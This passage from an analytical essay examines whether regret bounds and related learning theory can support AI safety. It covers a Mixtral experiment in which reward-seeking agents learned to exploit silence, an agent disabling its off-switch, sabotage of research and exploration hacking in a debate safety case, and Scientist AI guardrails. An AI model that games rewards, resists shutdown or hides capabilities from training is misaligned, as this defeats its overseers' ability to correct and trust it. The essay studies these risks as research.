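4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-seeking policy a share of at least 2^(−Δ). The agent can follow that policy for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most Δ bits.

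The number Δ is roughly the combined length of programs that describe the reward, the event and one number about the agent's history, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. If Δ is 300 bits and the developer allows an average of 0.1 bits per action, then over 10,000 actions the agent has a budget of 1,000 bits, more than three times the 300 it needs.

The log(1/w) bound guarantees that a Bayesian mixture predicts nearly as well as any of its hypotheses. The property behind this guarantee also stops the mixture from ruling out a simple policy that no human would follow.

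More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues proved that as data accumulate, the complexity of describing the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

### How far does the experiment support the theorem?

No real system performs Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how positive the student's replies sounded. Its base policy was also Mixtral, and they limited its total divergence from that policy to either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

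The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, which makes a long exchange of empty replies a reliable source of reward. With 20 nats, the agents used much of their budget early on to establish the silence, and continuing it used little more. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, they were silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and to those of the 10-nat agents in 85%.

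Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the base model gives simple behaviour more probability than people do, as the theorem predicts for a Bayesian imitator.

The experiment's support for the theorem is fairly weak, and Cohen and colleagues say that the results don't directly validate the theory. The reward-seeking policy in the theorem is simple because "maximize this reward" is a short instruction, while silence is simple for a different reason. The experiment also has no unprecedented event to trigger the change. Nobody measured how often silence or blank lines occur in Mixtral's training data, which may contain many broken or half-empty transcripts. An ordinary predictor that had learned those frequencies would give the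 agent the same opportunity. The evidence comes from six agents with one model and one reward, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had earned less reward than the others.

A better test would compare behaviours that are equally absent from the training data but differ in description length. If the base model acts like a Bayesian imitator, the agent should need to diverge less from it to produce the behaviours with shorter descriptions.

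If the base policy gives some pattern of actions a probability p, an agent can follow that pattern every time with a total divergence of log(1/p) from the base policy. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows any pattern with a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. This doesn't depend on the theorem or on the base policy being Bayesian. Cohen and colleagues rightly advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token. When they made conversations longer without raising the limit, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

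They also propose a different imitator. It uses only the hypotheses with the most posterior weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these hypotheses gives an action 30% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, an agent constrained to stay close to this imitator stays at least as close to the trusted humans as its budget requires. The number of requests for help over T steps grows no faster than T^⅔.

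But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator. Its guarantee also assumes that its hypotheses include the true description of the humans, so the guarantee covers an imitator that is uncertain but not one that is misspecified.

### What should a developer act on?

A developer should act mainly on the bounds in which regret grows with the model's error, because they show which quantities to control. If an agent has ten options and the tolerance is 0.01 regret per step, the misspecification term requires predictions within about 0.003 of the truth, or 0.0006 with the theorem's constant included. Cutting the options from 100 to ten reduces the term by a factor of about three. Because the term grows linearly with the number of steps, a short trial that goes well is weak evidence of what total losses will be over a long deployment.

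Nobody can determine ε from the agent's own data, but an adversarial search like the one against KataGo can find a lower limit on it. Suppose the search finds situations where the predictions are off by 0.3. If these make up one situation in 10,000 and the other predictions are exact, the root-mean-square error is 0.003 and the misspecification term is about 0.01 per step for ten options, before constants. If someone can steer the agent into such situations every time, the term is about 0.95 per step and the guarantee is useless. Foster and colleagues' bound, which uses the average error, also assumes that the sequence of situations doesn't depend on the agent's actions. A developer whose agent faces opponents therefore has to use the largest error, however rare it is in ordinary use.

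## What would a regret bound show about safety?

If someone proved a regret bound for a deployed agent, and the bound covered the agent's environment, the agent's total loss would be close to the lowest achievable. Whether that makes the agent safe depends on how much harm a few actions can do and on what the loss measures.

If regret is at most √T and each loss is between 0 and 1, an agent that takes 100 million actions has a regret of at most 10,000, or 0.0001 per action. But the bound limits only the total. If the worst possible action has a loss of 1, the agent could take it 10,000 times without exceeding the bound. If that action is as bad as a million ordinary mistakes, each ordinary mistake has a loss of one millionth. An agent that made such a mistake on every action would then lose only 100 in total, which is also within the bound.

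If regret counts everything that follows from an act, a regret bound gives more protection against irreversible acts than it seems to. An agent that enters Hell on its first step loses nearly 100 million units, so an expected regret of 10,000 limits the chance of this to about 1 in 10,000. An agent that always enters Hell when 10,000 steps remain could still meet the bound, and any harm after the last step isn't counted. However, no algorithm can have such a bound over a class that contains both of the two-button environments. Some bounds get around this by excluding traps or redefining regret, but they don't protect against irreversible acts.

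### Low-stakes settings

One response is to use such agents only where no small number of decisions matters much. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, makes this precise with two numbers. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the expected outcome if the system behaves well from then on. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is for the system's total performance over T decisions to be within the order of

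ρ · k · √T

of an aligned system's. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, this is a million units over 100 million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. An agent that could cause a catastrophe in one step makes ρ enormous, so its setting doesn't qualify.

In such a setting, developers don't have to anticipate every situation. When the agent's inputs change, it may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. Christiano concludes that the main remaining problem is finding a good objective. A bad objective could still be disastrous, because the world might deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

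The argument depends on a regret bound for SGD, which theorists have proven only for convex losses. Christiano expects neural networks to satisfy something similar. If SGD can't find the best network, he argues, this hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best network SGD can find. This is reasonable for his purpose, but it weakens the guarantee. A network that fails to learn a 50-bit parity function would have low regret by this standard, provided SGD couldn't have found a better one. Christiano calls the argument heuristic and says he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

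### Asking a human first

Kosoy designed delegative reinforcement learning for settings where the stakes are high, such as surgery or flying a spacecraft, and where no simulation is accurate enough to train in. At each step, the agent can act or let a human advisor act in its place. Each of its hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The algorithm works like this:

1. The agent draws a hypothesis according to its current weights and finds the best action under it.
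2. It checks whether every hypothesis it still considers possible gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state.
3. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it lets the advisor choose and observes the choice.
4. It updates the weights and drops any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold. From time to time it draws a new hypothesis.

The check in the second step works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe, even if the agent hasn't seen the advisor take it. The main danger is that the agent drops the true hypothesis after some misleading observations.

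For an effective lifetime of 100 million steps, the agent delegates on the order of 100 times and has normalized regret on the order of 0.01. These figures leave out constants and the number of hypotheses, N. The regret bound is proportional to N^1.5, so with 1,000 hypotheses it guarantees nothing until the agent's lifetime exceeds roughly 10¹⁸ steps.

The assumptions are also demanding. One of the agent's hypotheses must be correct about both the environment and the advisor, and the agent must see the full state. In every state, the advisor must have some chance of taking the best long-run action and must never make a fatal mistake, which a human expert such as a surgeon couldn't guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover a neural network that has learned to ask for help, because it applies to an algorithm that checks an explicit list of hypotheses.

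Kosoy later proposed a method for advisors who sometimes enter traps. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that imagines five things the human might do in the next hour and picks the one it expects the human to be happiest with later. If the human's behaviour has a 1% chance of disaster in that hour, the agent's choice has at most a 5% chance, even if it always picks a disastrous option when there is one. The agent can take over when the expected benefit outweighs this added risk. The human no longer has to be infallible but must judge the risk of disaster accurately.

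### The reward and what people wanted

A regret bound applies to the reward used in the theorem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that standard theory defines reward in terms of what the agent observes, whereas people also care about things nobody observes directly, such as how many people suffer from malaria. An agent rewarded for low numbers of reported malaria cases could have zero regret by closing the clinics that report them.

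Rewarding the agent for its best estimate of the true number of cases, given everything it has observed, would not necessarily fix this problem. The estimate is an average over possible worlds, so a guarantee that the estimated number will be good in each environment doesn't imply that the true number will be.

If the reward is nearly right, the damage is limited. If it never differs from what people want by more than β per step, the agent's regret by people's standard over T steps is at most its regret on the reward plus 2βT. With β = 0.001 and 100 million steps, the second term is 200,000, or 20 times the 10,000 units that the regret bound allows. A better learning algorithm doesn't reduce this term. If the agent can find situations where the reward is badly wrong, as the malaria agent does, β is large and the guarantee is useless.

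### Does corrigibility follow from a regret bound?

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Byrnes describes how a regret bound might be used to prove that an agent is corrigible. Researchers would choose an objective on which seizing control of the off-switch scores badly, then prove that their agent has low regret on that objective and therefore won't seize the switch. Byrnes can't point to a specific flaw in this argument but finds it too easy, because whenever he considers a realistic design for highly capable AI, making it provably corrigible looks very hard.

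His suspicion is partly justified, because much of the difficulty is in choosing the objective. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 units of reward per step, has 1,000 steps left, and earns nothing after a shutdown. If it accepts shutdown, it loses 500 units. If it can disable the switch while losing very little reward, the best policy for this objective disables it, and an agent with low enough regret would have to do the same. A regret bound helps only after someone has found an objective on which accepting shutdown is the better choice.

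Byrnes's other objection concerns inner alignment, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. He thinks capable learners need goal-directed search, which could acquire goals of its own, and anyone proving low regret would have to explain why it doesn't. He attributes to Kosoy the opposing view that a system's inner goals don't matter if a theorem guarantees that its outputs are good.

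These positions are compatible. Suppose a system behaves well for 50 million actions and then works against its developers for another 50 million, losing one unit with each harmful action. Its regret is 50 million, so a bound of 10,000 over all 100 million actions would rule this out, whatever the system's goals were. Byrnes doubts that anyone can prove such a bound without solving inner alignment, and Kosoy's view doesn't refute this. The bound would have to cover deployment as well as training, and it wouldn't exclude a system that needs only a few harmful acts to succeed. So in a low-stakes setting, a bound on outputs is enough if the objective is right.

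Even there, the guarantee covers only the outputs the designers intended. An agent might also affect the world by exploiting a bug in the computer it runs on. Kosoy has suggested running the agent under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

### A safety case based on debate

Two research programmes try to get guarantees of this kind for neural networks. One is at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research with false results. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the developers reset the data centre.

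The developers train the system through a debate between two models. One breaks its argument for an answer into smaller claims, and the other gives each claim a probability. A model that simulates human judges decides who wins. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both debaters. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the game's global equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its policy.
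2. Near this equilibrium, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues express the overall claim as a regret bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T,

which is Christiano's bound plus a term for the remaining errors. With ρ = k = 1, ε′ = 0.001 and 100 million actions, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100,000. As with misspecification, the linear term eventually dominates.

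For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible and that the errors in a run are coordinated. If a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.001, the developers should expect about ten errors. The system is safe only if successful sabotage takes considerably more than ten errors. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from accumulating over many runs, although copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

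The biggest gap is in the first claim. Efficient methods can solve games small enough to write out as a table, but nobody has shown that SGD reaches the equilibrium of a debate between large networks. It might get stuck at a local optimum. The models might also avoid strategies that would earn high reward so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore need evidence that the models aren't missing reward they could earn, and they don't yet know how to get that evidence. One idea is to train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They would rather work on detecting missed reward than on detecting hidden goals because the first problem is easier to define.

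The second claim also has gaps, because it assumes that the human judgements have little systematic error and that a dishonest debater can't win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 compression bound can guarantee a low error rate on new tasks after reinforcement learning, but only if the tasks resemble those in training and a program can check the answers. Debate, however, is meant for answers that are hard to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after they are developed, whereas established safety engineering looks for ways to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate proposal is less open to this criticism than most, since it specifies the training method, the isolated data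 centre and continued training during use.

### Scientist AI

The other programme aims to avoid building an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals. One part generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. The system could serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

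The safety argument depends on Bayesian averaging. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and an action is harmless under one and fatal under the other. A network trained in the usual way may learn only the first theory and allow the action. A Bayesian average gives a 50% probability of harm, so the guardrail blocks the action.

Most of the evidence about SGD and Bayesian posteriors concerns whether ordinary training happens to approximate a posterior. Bengio and colleagues instead propose training networks specifically to match one. Their training objective rewards a network for generating each theory with probability proportional to the theory's prior weight times the probability the theory gives to the data. The loss is zero only when the network matches the posterior exactly. The network can generate its own training examples, so more computing power should bring it closer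 to the posterior even without new data.

This guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit. With a realistic amount, the network may never try some of the good theories. If a theory with a posterior probability of 10% implies that an action is certain to cause harm, missing it could lower the estimated risk from 10% to zero. The network's performance on the theories it has tried wouldn't reveal the omission. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the system will find better ones. They also propose wider safety margins where the network's estimates are uncertain, which helps more with small errors in known theories than with missing theories.

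Bengio and colleagues say it remains to be shown how these training methods scale. When they wrote, the methods had been tested only on specialized problems whose theories were short enough for fairly small networks to generate. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to choose the language in which the system expresses theories. That language determines both the system's prior and which truths it can represent.

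Each programme specifies an objective whose optimum would be safe. Both therefore depend on SGD coming close enough to that optimum, which has not been proved for either.

### What AISI asks of learning theory

AISI's *Learning Theory* lists several of the missing pieces as open problems for the institute's Alignment Project. Two come directly from the debate safety case: a way to detect whether a model is stuck at a local minimum, and a way to keep its error rate at ε after deployment. Another is a limit on how quickly a model loses its safety constraints during further training. The list also includes a computable prior like Kosoy's frugal universal prior, so that proofs could apply to systems that run on real hardware.

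AISI asks when an agent can learn what people value from limited feedback. If it can't learn this exactly, it might still learn upper and lower limits on the true reward that are tight enough to rule out actions that might be catastrophic. AISI also asks whether a system could decline to answer unsafe questions while its overall regret stays bounded.

The most ambitious request is for an algorithm with sublinear regret even when the environment contains traps and lies outside the hypothesis class. The two-button example shows that no algorithm can achieve this in every environment if regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment. AISI suggests password-guessing games as a test. If the terminal in such a game locks forever after one wrong guess, an agent without the password can't compete with one that knows it. A solution would have to restrict the traps, give the agent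 a helper like Kosoy's advisor, or compare the agent with a policy that has no more information than the agent does.

### What developers rely on now

AI companies currently argue for safety without regret bounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, none of which is a theorem about learning. They include the claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that its assessments would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, as the theory suggests.

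Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

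The part of Anthropic's case that rests on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development. Buhl and colleagues' safety case is meant to cover models used for automated AI research.
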